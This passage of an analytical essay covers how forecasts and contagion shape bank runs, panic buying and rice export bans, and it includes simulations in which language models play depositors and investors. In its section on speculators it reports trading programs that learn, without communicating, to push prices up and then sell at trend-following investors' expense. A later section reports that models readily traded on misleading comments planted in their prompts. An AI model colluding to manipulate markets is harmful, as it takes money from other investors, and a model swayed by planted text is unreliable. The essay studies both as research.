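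Social media probably made the run on SVB faster, but it is hard to say by how much, because withdrawals also prompt people to tweet about a bank. If a few large depositors moved most of the money, the run depended on what they read and heard, some of which would have been in private messages and phone calls. There is also no sign that a published probability started the run. The run is good evidence that news can now empty a bank in about a day, which leaves very little time to correct a mistaken forecast.

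### Language models as stand-ins for depositors

Researchers can't repeat the events of March 2023 without the tweets, so they have turned to simulations. The AI experiments in the rest of this section are all simulations, in which no real depositor or investor had money at stake.

Rajan and Ruaño simulated SVB, First Republic and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, played every depositor. In each round, it received the bank's finances, the latest withdrawal rate and posts from the depositor's social network. It then chose whether to withdraw and could write a post. Rajan and Ruaño tuned the network to the Twitter activity of March 2023. In their main run, SVB failed after losing 30% of its deposits and First Republic after losing 40%, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived.

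They then switched off some of the ways in which the panic could spread to First Republic, and ran each version 20 times:

| What could spread the panic | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| News of SVB's troubles only | 1 of 20 |
| Social networks within each bank only | 1 of 20 |
| Links between the two banks' depositors only | 4 of 20 |
| Links and social networks | 13 of 20 |
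| All three | 17 of 20 |

Links between the banks spread the panic from one to another, and the social network then amplified it. Together they did far more damage than either did separately. The further increase from 13 failures to 17 could easily be due to chance. Rajan and Ruaño also report that First Republic usually survives if the spread of news about SVB stays below a tipping point. That is hard to reconcile with the 13 failures that occurred when this news did not spread at all.

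The larger problem is that Rajan and Ruaño's standard prompt made depositors more likely to withdraw if neighbours expressed worry or many people had withdrawn in the last round. They also scripted SVB's decline. The simulation is therefore useful for studying how a panic spreads between banks once depositors copy each other, but it is not evidence that they would do so without being instructed to.

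A bank's promise that it will survive is also a public forecast. Sophia Kazinnik, one of the economists behind the mutual fund experiment, tested such promises in *Bank Run, Interrupted*. She gave a language model a representative range of depositor profiles, showed each simulated depositor a viral post designed to cause panic, and randomly varied the bank's response. Intentions to withdraw were much lower when the message was direct and personal, strongly reassured depositors, and explicitly said the bank would survive. Such simulations could help a bank choose which messages to test on people. But the simulated depositors had no money at stake, whereas SVB's real customers would have lost money if they had believed a reassuring message that turned out to be wrong.

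### When AI systems make the decision

In those studies, the language models simulated people. Anand and colleagues instead studied what would happen if AI systems did the investing themselves, replacing the 30 active investors in the mutual fund with two kinds of AI.

The first kind used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method common in algorithmic trading. Each program keeps a running estimate of what redeeming and staying pay at each level of θ, and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The programs trained for 500,000 rounds, and Anand and colleagues repeated the process 25 times. When every program was given θ, they all redeemed when it was below about 0.558 and stayed when it was higher, close to the theoretical threshold of 0.572.

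The programs did much worse in a version where the fund doubles its money with probability θ and otherwise loses everything. Average returns are the same as before, so investors who care only about averages should behave the same way. But the Q-learning programs now redeemed together whenever θ was below about 0.85. At a θ of 0.8, they were giving up an average payoff of 1.6 for a guaranteed payoff of 1.

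Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. Each result moves a program's estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Five failures in a row, each paying nothing, would lower an estimate of 1.6 for staying to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from redeeming. After that the program rarely stays, so it gets few results that could raise the estimate again. When Anand and colleagues let a failed fund repay 0.75 instead of nothing, and lowered the payoff from success to keep the average the same, the programs stayed at values of θ about 20 points lower than before.

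For the second kind, Anand and colleagues made 30 separate calls to DeepSeek's R1 language model, one for each investor, with the same instructions. The possibility of failure made almost no difference to the model's decisions, because it worked out average payoffs correctly. All 30 investors redeemed when θ was below 0.5, and all stayed when it was above 0.77. In between, they split, depending on what their written reasoning assumed about the others. Some copies predicted that the others would choose the outcome that was best for everybody, and stayed. Others assumed that each investor was equally likely to redeem or stay, or prepared for the worst, and redeemed. The copies' arithmetic was good. For a θ of 0.6, for example, they worked out that staying stops being worthwhile once 20 others redeem.

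Copies of the same model split even though Anand and colleagues had set its randomness to zero. Nothing in the instructions favoured one belief about the others, so tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to send the copies down different lines of reasoning.

Slightly different private estimates of θ made the copies reason alike and, as global games theory predicts, gave them a way to form expectations about each other. In one round that Anand and colleagues examined closely, all 30 copies assumed that the others would redeem below some threshold. With θ at 0.55, 16 redeemed, while the theory predicts about 22 on average. The match was closer over the full range of θ.

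In a summary for the European Central Bank, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the same researchers conclude that stability depends on the kind of AI as well as on the economy. That seems right, but their specific results could easily change with a newer model or a different prompt. They tested one language model from 2025, and it redeemed less often when they described the same choice without mentioning funds or money.

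### Speculators who start the rush

AI traders might also profit from starting a rush. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes joint simulations with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which several programs trade on private information about an asset, while trend-following investors buy when its price rises and sell when it falls. The programs use a version of Q-learning that plans ahead. When good news arrives, they push the price well above what the news justifies, then sell at the trend-followers' expense. They learn to do this together without communicating.

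Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, explains why this is harder than ordinary price-fixing. Once the price is far too high, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others do. If the bubble never grows large, it is hard to punish whoever spoiled it. The programs overcame both problems by learning rules based on past prices. They can also drive a price too low and profit from the recovery, which would look like a panic to other investors. They settled on these strategies when trend-following was strong.

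Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because being in a laboratory does not change how a program behaves. But the simulated market also has to resemble a real one, with realistic trend-followers and rivals who might notice the scheme and bet against it.

An AI forecaster that treats market prices as evidence would be a kind of trend-follower. If speculators pushed down a bank's share price, the forecaster might raise its published probability of a run, and depositors who never look at share prices would see the higher probability. Nobody has simulated this combination yet.

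### Whether a shared model makes runs likelier

Many people now ask the same few AI systems for advice. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a figure of 80.5% for one provider's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Whether relying on the same systems makes a run more likely depends partly on what people would have done without them.

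Consider the mutual fund with θ at 0.6. Those who stay lose out if 21 or more of the 30 active investors redeem. The table compares the chance of this when the investors decide independently with the chance when they all follow one answer from a shared model:

| Chance that an investor redeems | Chance of a damaging run, separate decisions | Chance of a damaging run, one shared answer |
|---|---|---|
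| 20% | almost none | 20% |
| 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% |

When investors decide independently, their decisions tend to balance out, so a run is unlikely unless most of them lean towards redeeming. If they all act on the same answer from a shared model, either everybody redeems or nobody does. This makes a run much more likely at a fund that few investors were thinking of leaving, and slightly less likely at one that most were about to leave anyway. Most of the time, few depositors are thinking of leaving most banks, so a shared model is on balance a danger if its users do get the same answer.

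Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that different models often do act alike. They gave seven language models 64 trading situations and compared the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This part was more similar among more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. Because of this similarity, averaging over any number of models would remove only about half of the variation in a single model's trades. The sample was small, and the 21 pairs compared all came from the same seven models, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would provide.

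Acting alike helped when the models had good information. In a simulated market, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every model's prompt in every round, all saying that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. When language models did all the trading except for the market maker's, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. But the comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they followed instructions, and real investors would see conflicting opinions.

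The best counterevidence is the mutual fund experiment, which shows that using the same model does not guarantee the same action. Given identical instructions, some of the 30 copies of a single model redeemed and others did not.

Kohli simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage 5% of total value in the standard case, and varied how many companies supplied the underlying models. Having fewer suppliers did not increase market-wide selling. The agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the large sell-offs came from automatic rules that cut risk when prices fell or became volatile. Varying those rules between clients, spreading trades over several days and pausing trading in a crisis together reduced the worst losses by 63%, while spreading clients among more suppliers changed them by only 0.2%.

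This reassurance does not apply very well to banks. In Kohli's market, an investor who dislikes one share can buy another, which leaves the total amount invested about the same. If thousands of depositors move their money from one bank to another, the total in the banking system also stays the same, but the first bank fails. Kohli finds that relying on few suppliers increases crowding in individual shares, which is a closer comparison to a bank run.

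A false belief spread by one supplier also did more damage when that supplier was large. A wrongly pessimistic view lowered the simulated market by 1.05% when it affected a supplier with 80% of the clients, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal suppliers. If all suppliers had the same false belief, the number of suppliers made almost no difference. The more rival models come to agree with each other, as Ross and colleagues found, the less protection people get from consulting several.

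These results conflict less than they appear to. The language models acted alike when their information pointed to an answer, whether or not that information was true. They split when the right answer depended on what the others would do and they had nothing to help them guess. A published probability of a run would help them guess, so it might well lead a divided group to act alike. None of these experiments tested that directly, but it would be easy to add one sentence to the instructions for the 30 simulated investors, giving them all the same forecast of a run. Measuring how many redeem as the forecast rises from 10% to 90% would give a response function for AI investors.

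## Shortage forecasts and hoarding by households and traders

A shortage forecast can do good by making people stock up, because those who buy rice before a bad harvest still have food when the harvest fails. A forecast of a bank run rarely helps in this way. But a shortage forecast can also empty the shops even when supply is normal. Its effect depends largely on whether prices rise when it comes out.

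### How storage softens a bad harvest

Suppose people in a country eat 100 units of rice a season at $100 a unit, and the price rises by $3 for every one-unit drop in the amount on sale. This season's harvest is 100 units, but a credible forecast puts the next one at 80. Storing a unit until the next harvest costs $6.

If nobody saw the poor harvest coming, people would eat 100 units this season and 80 the next, when the price would jump to $160. A trader who believes the forecast can buy rice now and sell it next season for much more. This raises today's price and lowers next season's. Traders stop once they have stored 9 units, when the gap between the two prices has shrunk to the $6 cost of storage.

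| | Eaten this season | Price | Eaten next season | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast, poor harvest | 100 | $100 | 80 | $160 |
| Forecast of a poor harvest, correct | 91 | $127 | 89 | $133 |
| Forecast of a poor harvest, false | 91 | $127 | 109 | $73 |

Economists call this competitive storage. The higher price makes people eat less now, and the rice they save reduces next season's shortfall from 20% to 11%. Storage cannot change the harvest, so publishing the harvest forecast does not affect its accuracy. A published price forecast of $160 would be self-defeating, however, and a forecaster who allowed for the traders' reaction would correctly announce $133.

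The price of rice rises 27% months before the poor harvest, which is hard on people who could barely afford it at $100. If the forecast is false, these people go without enough rice needlessly, and the traders lose $60 on every unit they stored. Traders therefore have a good reason to check a forecast before acting on it.

Households have much less reason than traders to check a shortage forecast, because a family that buys too much toilet paper will use it eventually. Klumpp and Su (2024) point out in *Stockpiling and Shortages* that the classic storage models describe professional traders, who profit by reselling, whereas a household stocks up for its own use, usually at a price the shop has fixed.

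### Why normal deliveries never catch up

If shops keep charging $100 for rice that will soon cost $133, everybody has a reason to buy early but no reason to eat less. The rice goes to whoever reaches the shop first. Each early buyer leaves less for the others, which gives them a reason to hurry too, as in a bank run (economists call this strategic complementarity).

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 households, each household uses one pack of toilet paper a week and keeps one week's supply at home. The shops hold 500 packs, or half a week's sales, and lorries deliver 1,000 packs a week. If a forecast of a shortage persuades every household to keep three weeks' supply, together they want 2,000 extra packs. The shops' stock covers the first 500, leaving households 1,500 packs short.

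A week and a half of deliveries might seem enough, but the households are still using 1,000 packs a week, which is exactly what the lorries bring. Normal deliveries therefore never catch up. The shelves stay bare until the factory sends more or people decide that they need less:

| Increase in deliveries | Weeks until every household has three weeks' supply | Weeks until the shelves are full again |
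|---|---|---|
| none | never | never |
| 5% | 30 | 40 |
| 10% | 15 | 20 |
| 25% | 6 | 8 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 |

Nobody in the town is using more toilet paper, and the factory is making as much as ever. The shops have run out, as forecast, but most households have not, and together they have more at home than usual. If households stop worrying, they can use up the 500 extra packs they bought. They will buy less while they do, which will leave just enough packs in the shops to refill the shelves.

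If the shops had held 2,500 packs instead of 500, the same rush would have left 500 on the shelves. The households are trying to buy 2,000 extra packs, but if the lorries did miss one week, the town would need at most 1,000.

### Whether hoarding needs a real shortage

Klumpp and Su prove that in their model, where prices are fixed and households are well informed, hoarding cannot sustain itself if supply covers what people use. A household will pay to store extra packs this week only if it expects empty shelves next week. Shelves will be empty next week only if other households are still adding to their stocks, which they will do only if they expect empty shelves the week after, and so on. Stocks would have to grow forever, which is impossible because storage space is limited. The townspeople in the example could make their mistake only because they believed a false forecast.

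When households stockpile, a tiny shortfall in supply can look like a severe shortage to shoppers. Suppose supply is 1% too small and every household tries to keep z packs at home. A household goes without only after z failed shopping trips in a row. If f is the chance that a trip fails, the share of households going without is f^z, which must equal the 1% shortfall, so f = 0.01^(1/z). The share of trips that fail is then 1% if households keep one pack, 10% if they keep two, 40% if they keep five and 63% if they keep ten, although 1% of households go without in every case.

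When storage is cheap and the shortfall is small, any level of hoarding in the model, from none to the most households can store, can be an equilibrium. A widely believed forecast could then influence which level a country reaches, much as the newspaper's forecast influenced what happened to the bank.

Theorists disagree about whether panic buying requires a real shortfall. Niedermayer, in *Dynamic Supply Function Equilibria*, finds that panic buying can cause shortages even when sellers have enough capacity, if buyers are risk-averse and unsure of that capacity. In a model by Schmidt, Westbrock and Hoegen (2023), the mere possibility of a supply interruption sets off a cascade of buying over several periods. These assumptions seem closer to the situation of a shopper who has just read that a shortage is 60% likely.

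The timing of a warning also matters. Noda and Teramoto (2024), in *A dynamic model of rational "panic buying"*, simulated toilet-paper buyers whose habits matched a Japanese survey. The shops held enough stock for two and a half weeks of sales. The simulated households then learned that shopping would become much harder in a week, as it did under Covid-19 restrictions, although the supply and use of toilet paper would stay the same.

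The households immediately raised their target stock of toilet paper from 6 weeks' use to 11.5. The share of households looking for toilet paper rose from 11% to 88%, and at the worst point fewer than 15% of those who reached a shop could buy any. The rush was worst when the warning came a few weeks ahead, and milder when it came earlier or later. Presumably, people with a long warning can spread out their purchases, and people with no warning have no time to stock up before supplies tighten. If real shoppers behave the same way, a forecast three weeks ahead could do more harm than one three months ahead.

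### American rice buyers in 2008

The best data on households come from the rice crisis of 2008. The world price rose from an average of $332 a tonne in 2007 to about $1,000 in spring 2008, after India and other exporters restricted sales. *A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding* (Hansman, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses weekly scanner records from 10,561 American shops. Between 19 April and 10 May 2008, the average shop sold over 11,000 ounces of rice a week, compared with just under 8,000 in other weeks. In the peak week, purchases were more than 65% above average. *Hoard Behavior and Commodity Bubbles* (Hong, de Paula and Singh) reports that households that already bought rice nearly doubled their buying around the peak.

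Almost all of this hoarding happened before shelf prices rose. Prices stayed flat until mid-May, then settled about 35% above their earlier average, while purchases fell back to normal. Prices that lag like this are called sticky. Chicago Booth's *How Retailers Inadvertently Contribute to Hoarding* attributes the lag partly to big retailers' fear of being accused of unfair price rises. By holding prices down, the retailers in effect gave shoppers a temporary discount of about 22%. Laws against price gouging can have the same effect if costs have risen permanently.

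Shoppers seem to have had some idea of which prices would rise. Where a product's price later rose most (the top quarter), purchases during the rush were more than double the average, but where it rose least (the bottom quarter), shoppers bought very little extra. To estimate how much of the hoarding was an attempt to beat price rises, Hansman and colleagues compared it with buying during ordinary sales promotions. When shoppers know that a price will go up by 10% at the end of a promotion, they buy about 12% more. So if purchases of a product rose by 60% in the crisis, and buyers cared only about its price, they must have expected it to rise by 50%.

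If bargain-hunting explained all the extra buying, a ten-point difference in these implied forecasts would have gone with a ten-point difference in actual price rises. The actual difference was only 1 to 1.5 points. Hansman and colleagues conclude that most of the extra buying was precaution against uncertain prices, and that bargain-hunting played a smaller part. Errors in measuring purchases would also lower that figure, so bargain-hunting may have mattered more than it suggests. An earlier version of *A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding* had rejected panic and precaution as explanations, so the division between motives depends a good deal on the method.

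The shoppers who expected rice prices to rise were right, but they probably did not cause the increase. Prices were still high at the end of 2009, long after the rush, which suggests that shops were passing on higher wholesale costs. The scanner records show what people bought but not how often they found the shelves empty. They also do not isolate the effect of any published forecast, although American Google searches for "rice" jumped in the same weeks, so the news probably contributed to the rush.

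### Panic buying in 2020

In Britain, spending on staples such as pasta, rice and canned food peaked on 14 March 2020, nine days before the first lockdown, at more than 80% above the same day in 2019. O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2021), in *Preparing for a pandemic*, followed 17,093 households that scanned everything they brought home. Most households had bought somewhat more than usual, although newspapers blamed a few greedy shoppers. In the 30 product categories with the largest increases, about 70% of the rise came from more frequent buying and the rest from bigger purchases. The shelves in the imaginary town emptied in the same way, with no household buying more than two extra packs.

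It also explains why purchase limits may do little. O'Connell and colleagues calculate that a limit of two units per product throughout the four weeks before lockdown would have cut the average increase in those categories only from 44% to 34%. Noda and Teramoto are more hopeful, because their simulated shoppers foresee fuller shelves and have less reason to rush. The British calculation leaves out any such effect, and nobody knows how large it would have been.

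Some of the stocking up was sensible, because people were about to eat nearly all their meals at home. Spending on staples stayed above its 2019 level during lockdown, though well below the March peak. But the households best able to cope with a shortage increased their purchases the most. Those with the highest social and economic status bought 54% more, compared with 33% more for those with the lowest.

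American rice buyers repeated the pattern of 2008. Hansman and colleagues found an extreme spike in sales at about 1,000 southern supermarkets in the week of 11–17 March, while the price was still slightly below its earlier average. The price rose by about 15% the following week. Bargain-hunting explained even less of the buying than it had in 2008.

In late February 2020, a false rumour spread in Japan that the pandemic would cause a shortage of toilet paper. Attempts to correct the rumour may have done more harm than the rumour itself. In a government survey, only 6.2% of people said they had believed the rumour. Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of correcting misinformation on social disruption*, estimated that among the most-shared tweets on the subject, those correcting the rumour received about 41 million views, compared with about 60,000 for those spreading it. Views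 of the corrections peaked on 28 February, the same day as toilet paper sales.

Iizuka and colleagues conclude that the corrections caused the rush. They argue that people who did not believe the rumour expected others to believe it, and so bought toilet paper before them. This is plausible, but the evidence is a regression on 19 days of data. Empty shelves also give people a reason to post corrections, and television and newspapers were covering the story at the same time. Still, a forecaster can't assume that announcing a low risk of a shortage will calm people, because they also learn from the announcement that somebody is worried about one.

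### The toilet-paper scare of 1973

The television host Johnny Carson is popularly said to have caused a toilet-paper shortage by joking about one, and parts of the story are well documented. On 11 December 1973, during the oil crisis, the Wisconsin congressman Harold Froehlich warned in a press release that the country might run seriously short of toilet paper within a few months, after noticing that a federal purchasing office could not get its usual number of bids. CBS News' *Remembering the great toilet paper shortage of 1973* recounts that Carson's writers picked up the warning but left out the word "potential". On 19 December, Carson told an audience of almost 20 million that there was "an acute shortage of toilet paper".

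The clearest contemporary evidence of empty shelves is modest. Snopes quotes a *St. Petersburg Times* report of 27 December, which found that of ten shops in the newspaper's part of Florida, three were selling toilet paper freely, five were rationing it and two had sold out. An executive at the Publix supermarket chain said customers were hoarding because of Carson's remarks. About a month after the joke, the manufacturer Scott Paper began allocating its supplies and blamed unfounded rumours for the excessive demand. Carson then told viewers there was no shortage.

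It is much less clear how much of this Carson caused. According to Mental Floss' *Wiped Out*, some days before the joke, customers at a supermarket in Appleton, Wisconsin, were taking toilet paper as fast as the staff could stock it. In the monologue quoted there, Carson said that toilet paper was already disappearing from the shelves. Later retellings are vaguer and more dramatic. Priceonomics describes millions of Americans swarming the shops, and Now I Know's *A Run on the Runs* says that the buying lasted roughly a month and reduced manufacturers' inventories to almost nothing.

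None of these accounts gives national sales figures or compares places where many people watched Carson with places where few did. It is reasonable to believe that Froehlich's warning and Carson's joke together made the shortage worse, since executives who saw the rush said so at the time. But Froehlich's forecast, the news coverage of it and a year of other shortages could have caused a lot of hoarding without Carson.

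### What an AI forecast could add

AI forecasts played no known part in any of these episodes, so their effect on hoarding is conjecture. The closest evidence on how fast and how widely shortage warnings spread comes from messages between people. When India restricted rice exports in July 2023, Indian Americans received WhatsApp warnings that rice was about to run out. The news agency AP (2023) reported that shoppers at one Texas chain wanted 10, 12 or 15 bags each, while a shop near Syracuse, New York, was emailing customers that it had plenty.

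Forecasts of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that can reduce Asian harvests, were adding to the worry. But according to the Food Security Portal's *Global rice markets face stresses from El Niño, India export restrictions*, a poor harvest was "far from a certainty", and the main crop forecasts still showed a small rise in world production. An AI system might have calmed the rush by giving worried shoppers those crop forecasts, or made it worse by repeating the WhatsApp messages with a probability attached.

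Personal advice could matter more than the forecast. "Keep two extra weeks' supply at home" is sensible advice for almost any family, but if an AI assistant gave it to all 1,000 households in the town on the same morning, they would want 2,000 packs from shops that hold 500. If the assistant spread the same advice over 20 weeks, the households would need only 100 extra packs a week, which a 10% increase in deliveries would cover. An AI assistant could advise different households in different weeks, which a newspaper cannot easily do.

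Automated purchasing would remove the delay between reading a forecast and going to the shop. Suppose a quarter of the town's households let a shopping program order two extra packs whenever the published chance of a shortage passes 30%. Within minutes, a revision from 29% to 31% would trigger orders for 500 packs, the shops' entire stock. The response function would jump at 30%, as it did at 50% for the officials who acted only on forecasts above that level. The forecaster might not know about the threshold.

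More accurate harvest forecasts should mostly help when traders use them, because traders would store more before poor harvests and less before good ones. The danger is that traders might all rely on the same system. Ordinarily, a trader who doubts a forecast can profit by selling rice to those who believe it, which holds the price down. If every trader relied on the same false forecast of an 80-unit harvest, nobody would sell, and people would pay $127 for rice until the harvest came in.

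## Shortage forecasts, government stockpiling and export bans

A trader who expects a poor harvest can only buy rice early and store it. A government that expects one can also stop rice from leaving the country. An export ban lowers the price at home and raises it abroad, so a forecast that persuades one exporting government to act can give the next one a reason to follow. The sequence usually runs like this:

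1. A forecast or an early price rise persuades importing countries that rice will be scarce, and they order more than they need at once.
2. Their orders raise the world price. Merchants in exporting countries sell more abroad, which raises the price at home too.
3. An exporting government limits exports to protect its own consumers.
4. Less rice reaches the world market, the price climbs again, and importers hurry to buy before other exporters close.
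5. Other exporting governments see the higher price and impose limits of their own.

Rice is especially prone to this because most countries eat nearly all the rice they grow. Only about a tenth of the world's crop is traded internationally, so a single large exporter or importer can move the price.

### The rice crisis of 2007–08

Rice prices rose more steeply in 2007–08 than at any other time in recent decades. They roughly tripled, to about $1,000 a tonne, even though world production was at a record high.

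India was the first to ban exports of non-basmati rice, in October 2007, because wheat was expensive and the government wanted more rice for its public food programme. It soon replaced the ban with a minimum export price, raised that price in steps, and reinstated the ban at the start of April 2008. Vietnam stopped new export contracts early in 2008, and Egypt and Cambodia announced bans in the spring. The Philippines, a very large importer, kept buying as the price rose. In April its government invited bids for 500,000 tonnes and received offers as high as about $1,200 a tonne, which other buyers and sellers could see.

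Japan's rice stockpile helped to end the crisis, although very little of it was ever exported. Trade agreements required Japan to import rice that few Japanese people wanted to eat, and it had about 1.5 million tonnes in store, much of it American. It needed American consent to sell this rice abroad. In May 2008 the rice analysts Tom Slayton and Peter Timmer publicly urged the US government to agree. Officials soon signalled that the rice could go to the Philippines, and the price began to fall. Vietnam resumed sales in the middle of the year and the Philippines bid less eagerly, which also helped to lower the price. By December rice cost less than $600 a tonne.

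In this crisis, governments reacted to prices and to each other, not to a forecast of a bad harvest. But if the mere prospect of Japanese rice could bring the price down, a credible forecast of scarcity could presumably push it up.

### Why one export limit leads to another

Giordani, Rocha and Ruta (2012), in *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Export Policy*, explain the later steps with a model in which people are loss-averse, meaning they mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Consumers feel a loss when food costs more than the price they are used to, and farmers feel one when the price drops below a lower level that they are used to. When the world price is between those two levels, a small exporting country does best to leave trade alone. When it rises above the consumers' level, the government taxes exports by just enough to hold the domestic price at that level. If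 the world price goes very high, the tax offsets only part of the rise.

One small country can do this without affecting anybody else. But all the exporters face the same world price, so they all act together. Let p₀ be the world price with no export taxes, p̄ the price that consumers are used to, and t the tax. The world price p* and the tax then satisfy

p* = p₀ + ηt and t = p* − p̄,

where η, a number between 0 and 1, is the rise in the world price for each dollar of tax. Together they give t = (p₀ − p̄)/(1 − η).

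Suppose consumers are used to paying $400 a tonne, extra orders from importers push the world price to $440, and η is 0.6:

| Round | Export tax | World price |
|---|---|---|
| Before any tax | none | $440 |
| 1 | $40 | $464 |
| 2 | $64 | $478 |
| 3 | $78 | $487 |
| Eventually | $100 | $500 |

The first $40 of tax offsets the original price rise. Exporters add the other $60 only because of each other's taxes. Consumers in the exporting countries still pay $400, while importing countries pay $500 instead of $440. Giordani and colleagues call this amplification a multiplier effect, and here the multiplier, 1/(1 − η), is 2.5.

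η depends on how readily buyers and sellers respond to the price. If importers buy almost as much rice however expensive it becomes, η is close to 1, and at 0.9 the multiplier would be 10. Importing governments that are stockpiling may buy more when the price is rising, which would push η higher.

This calculation is the same whatever made importers place the extra orders, so a false forecast that raised the price by $40 would set off the same taxes as a failed harvest that did the same. The total increase depends heavily on the starting price. If rice had cost $350 before the forecast, the orders would have raised it to $390, consumers would have felt no loss, and no government would have reacted. From $380, the orders would have raised it to $420 and the taxes would then have raised it to $450, a total increase of $70 instead of $40.

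Export taxes in this model are strategic complements, like withdrawals in a bank run, so a higher tax in one country gives others more reason to raise theirs. But the model has only one equilibrium, because each dollar of tax raises the world price by less than a dollar. If importers discover that the forecast was false and stop buying extra, the taxes come down again.

Governments often ban exports outright, which can keep prices high after stockpiling ends. Suppose two large exporters each ban exports whenever the world price is above $450, and each ban adds $60 to the price. At $400, neither has a ban. If a few weeks of stockpiling raise the price to $460, both governments impose bans and the price reaches $580. When the stockpiling ends, the price falls only to $520, which is still above $450, so both bans stay. The market is stable both at $400 with open trade and at $520 with two bans,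 and a brief scare is enough to move it from the first to the second.

### Evidence from 2008–10

Giordani and colleagues tested their model on monthly data for 125 countries and 29 food products from 2008 to 2010, when food prices were almost 60% above their 1990–2006 average. They counted 85 export restrictions, nearly half of them bans. These covered about 9% of world trade in food and almost 35% of trade in rice.

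Giordani and colleagues found that a government was more likely to restrict exports of a product if other countries' restrictions already covered more of the trade in it. Doubling that share raised the probability of a new restriction by about 2% on average and 4% for staple foods. Most of the effect came from countries with more than a tenth of world exports. The world price was a much weaker predictor of new restrictions once they accounted for other countries' restrictions.

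They regard this as support for the model, but it doesn't fit it well, because in the version with small exporters one country's tax affects another only by raising the world price. If restrictions elsewhere predict new ones even when the price is held constant, governments may be watching each other directly or all reacting to the same news.

The paper's best-known estimate is that a 1% increase in the share of trade under restriction raised food prices by 1.1%. The 1% is a relative increase, so going from 20% of trade to 22% would raise prices by about 11%. That cannot hold everywhere, since going from 1% of trade to 2% would more than double prices. *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy*, a later version by Giordani, Rocha and Ruta, covers 77 countries and 33 products up to 2011 and includes measures importers took to encourage imports. It reports that staple prices were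 1.1–2.8% higher for each additional percentage point of trade covered. Going from 20% to 22% would then raise prices by between 2% and 6%, which is more plausible.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here because export restrictions raise prices and high prices lead to restrictions. The 2012 paper tries to isolate each direction with events that should directly affect only one side. It uses rainfall in the main producing countries to predict prices, and it uses upcoming elections in those countries and restrictions on related foods to predict restrictions. The paper includes elections on the reasoning that governments give in to farmers before a vote and so restrict exports less. That was true on average in the data, but it isn't a general rule. A 2023 news story carried by India Seatrade News predicted that India would prolong its export curbs to hold down food prices before an election.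 Restrictions on related foods are a doubtful choice too, because a government may restrict both wheat and rice exports out of the same fear.

Giordani and colleagues found similar results when they compared new restrictions with conditions two or three months earlier. That helps to rule out reverse causation but not a shared forecast. If the Indian and Vietnamese governments read the same drought forecast in May, India might restrict exports in June and Vietnam in August without either influencing the other. The regressions include no measure of forecasts, so they cannot distinguish this from one country's restriction prompting another's. The multiplier is probably real, given how often large exporters have followed one another, but its size is much less certain.

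### India's ban of July 2023

On 20 July 2023, India banned exports of non-basmati white rice. Rice cost over 11% more in India than a year earlier, the monsoon had been uneven, and a strengthening El Niño threatened the crop. The rice price index of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) rose almost 10% in August, to a 15-year high. India then put a duty on parboiled rice exports and a minimum price on basmati exports. Importers rushed to secure supplies, according to S&P Global's *Policies and El Niño* (2026). India lifted the ban in September 2024.

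This episode is better evidence of a ban's effect than the 2008 crisis, because one country with around 40% of world exports acted suddenly and the price jumped within weeks. Buyers were also worried about El Niño forecasts at the time, so the ban may not account for all of the rise.

The 2023 story in India Seatrade News mentioned forecasts that India's rice crop could fall by as much as 8%, which would have been its first fall in eight years. But *India doubles rice sale target as price concerns loom* (Reuters, 2026) reported that production was about to fall for the first time in a decade, so it cannot have fallen in 2023. The forecasts of a poor harvest were therefore wrong, but fear of one helped to make rice scarce and expensive for importers, so anyone who had forecast that was right.

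### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

A real blockage and then a forecast have tested these ideas in 2026. War broke out in Iran on 28 February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. About a fifth of the world's traded oil and a third of its traded urea, the main nitrogen fertiliser, normally pass through the strait.

Evenett, Hoekman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Active Custodianship of the WTO*, counted 203 policy measures by 77 jurisdictions in under seven weeks. Seventeen of those jurisdictions imposed export barriers, on fuel, gas, fertiliser and food. Most of the other measures applied at home:

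| Type of measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Managing supply (releasing reserves, rationing, banning hoarding) | 55 |
| Subsidies and tax cuts | 38 |
| Price controls | 26 |
| Export barriers | 24 |

Several of the export barriers came within days of each other, and Evenett and colleagues see this as the beginning of contagion. They may be right, but the closure hit everyone at once, so governments would have acted at about the same time even if they had ignored each other. The episode also began because ships really could not get out, not because of a forecast.

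Some governments told producers to stop exporting without announcing it. Evenett and colleagues argue that suspicion of such hidden limits could set off a cascade, because importers and rival exporters assume the worst. Hidden limits also leave forecasters with an incomplete record of who has restricted what.

A few exporters' decisions can strongly affect fertiliser prices. Urea prices roughly doubled by the end of April. In *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, Arita, Wang and Glauber simulated policy changes by exporters outside the Gulf. Withholding another million tonnes of urea would raise its price by $29 a tonne, and withholding 3.5 million tonnes would raise it by $134. The price rises disproportionately with larger cuts because factories cannot quickly produce more and many farmers pay subsidised prices that barely change. If exporters instead returned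 to their earlier volumes, the price would fall below its pre-crisis level by early 2027, with China supplying about 5 of the extra 6.1 million tonnes. A published forecast of Chinese export policy could therefore influence the fertiliser market more than a forecast about any farm.

### El Niño and rice in 2026

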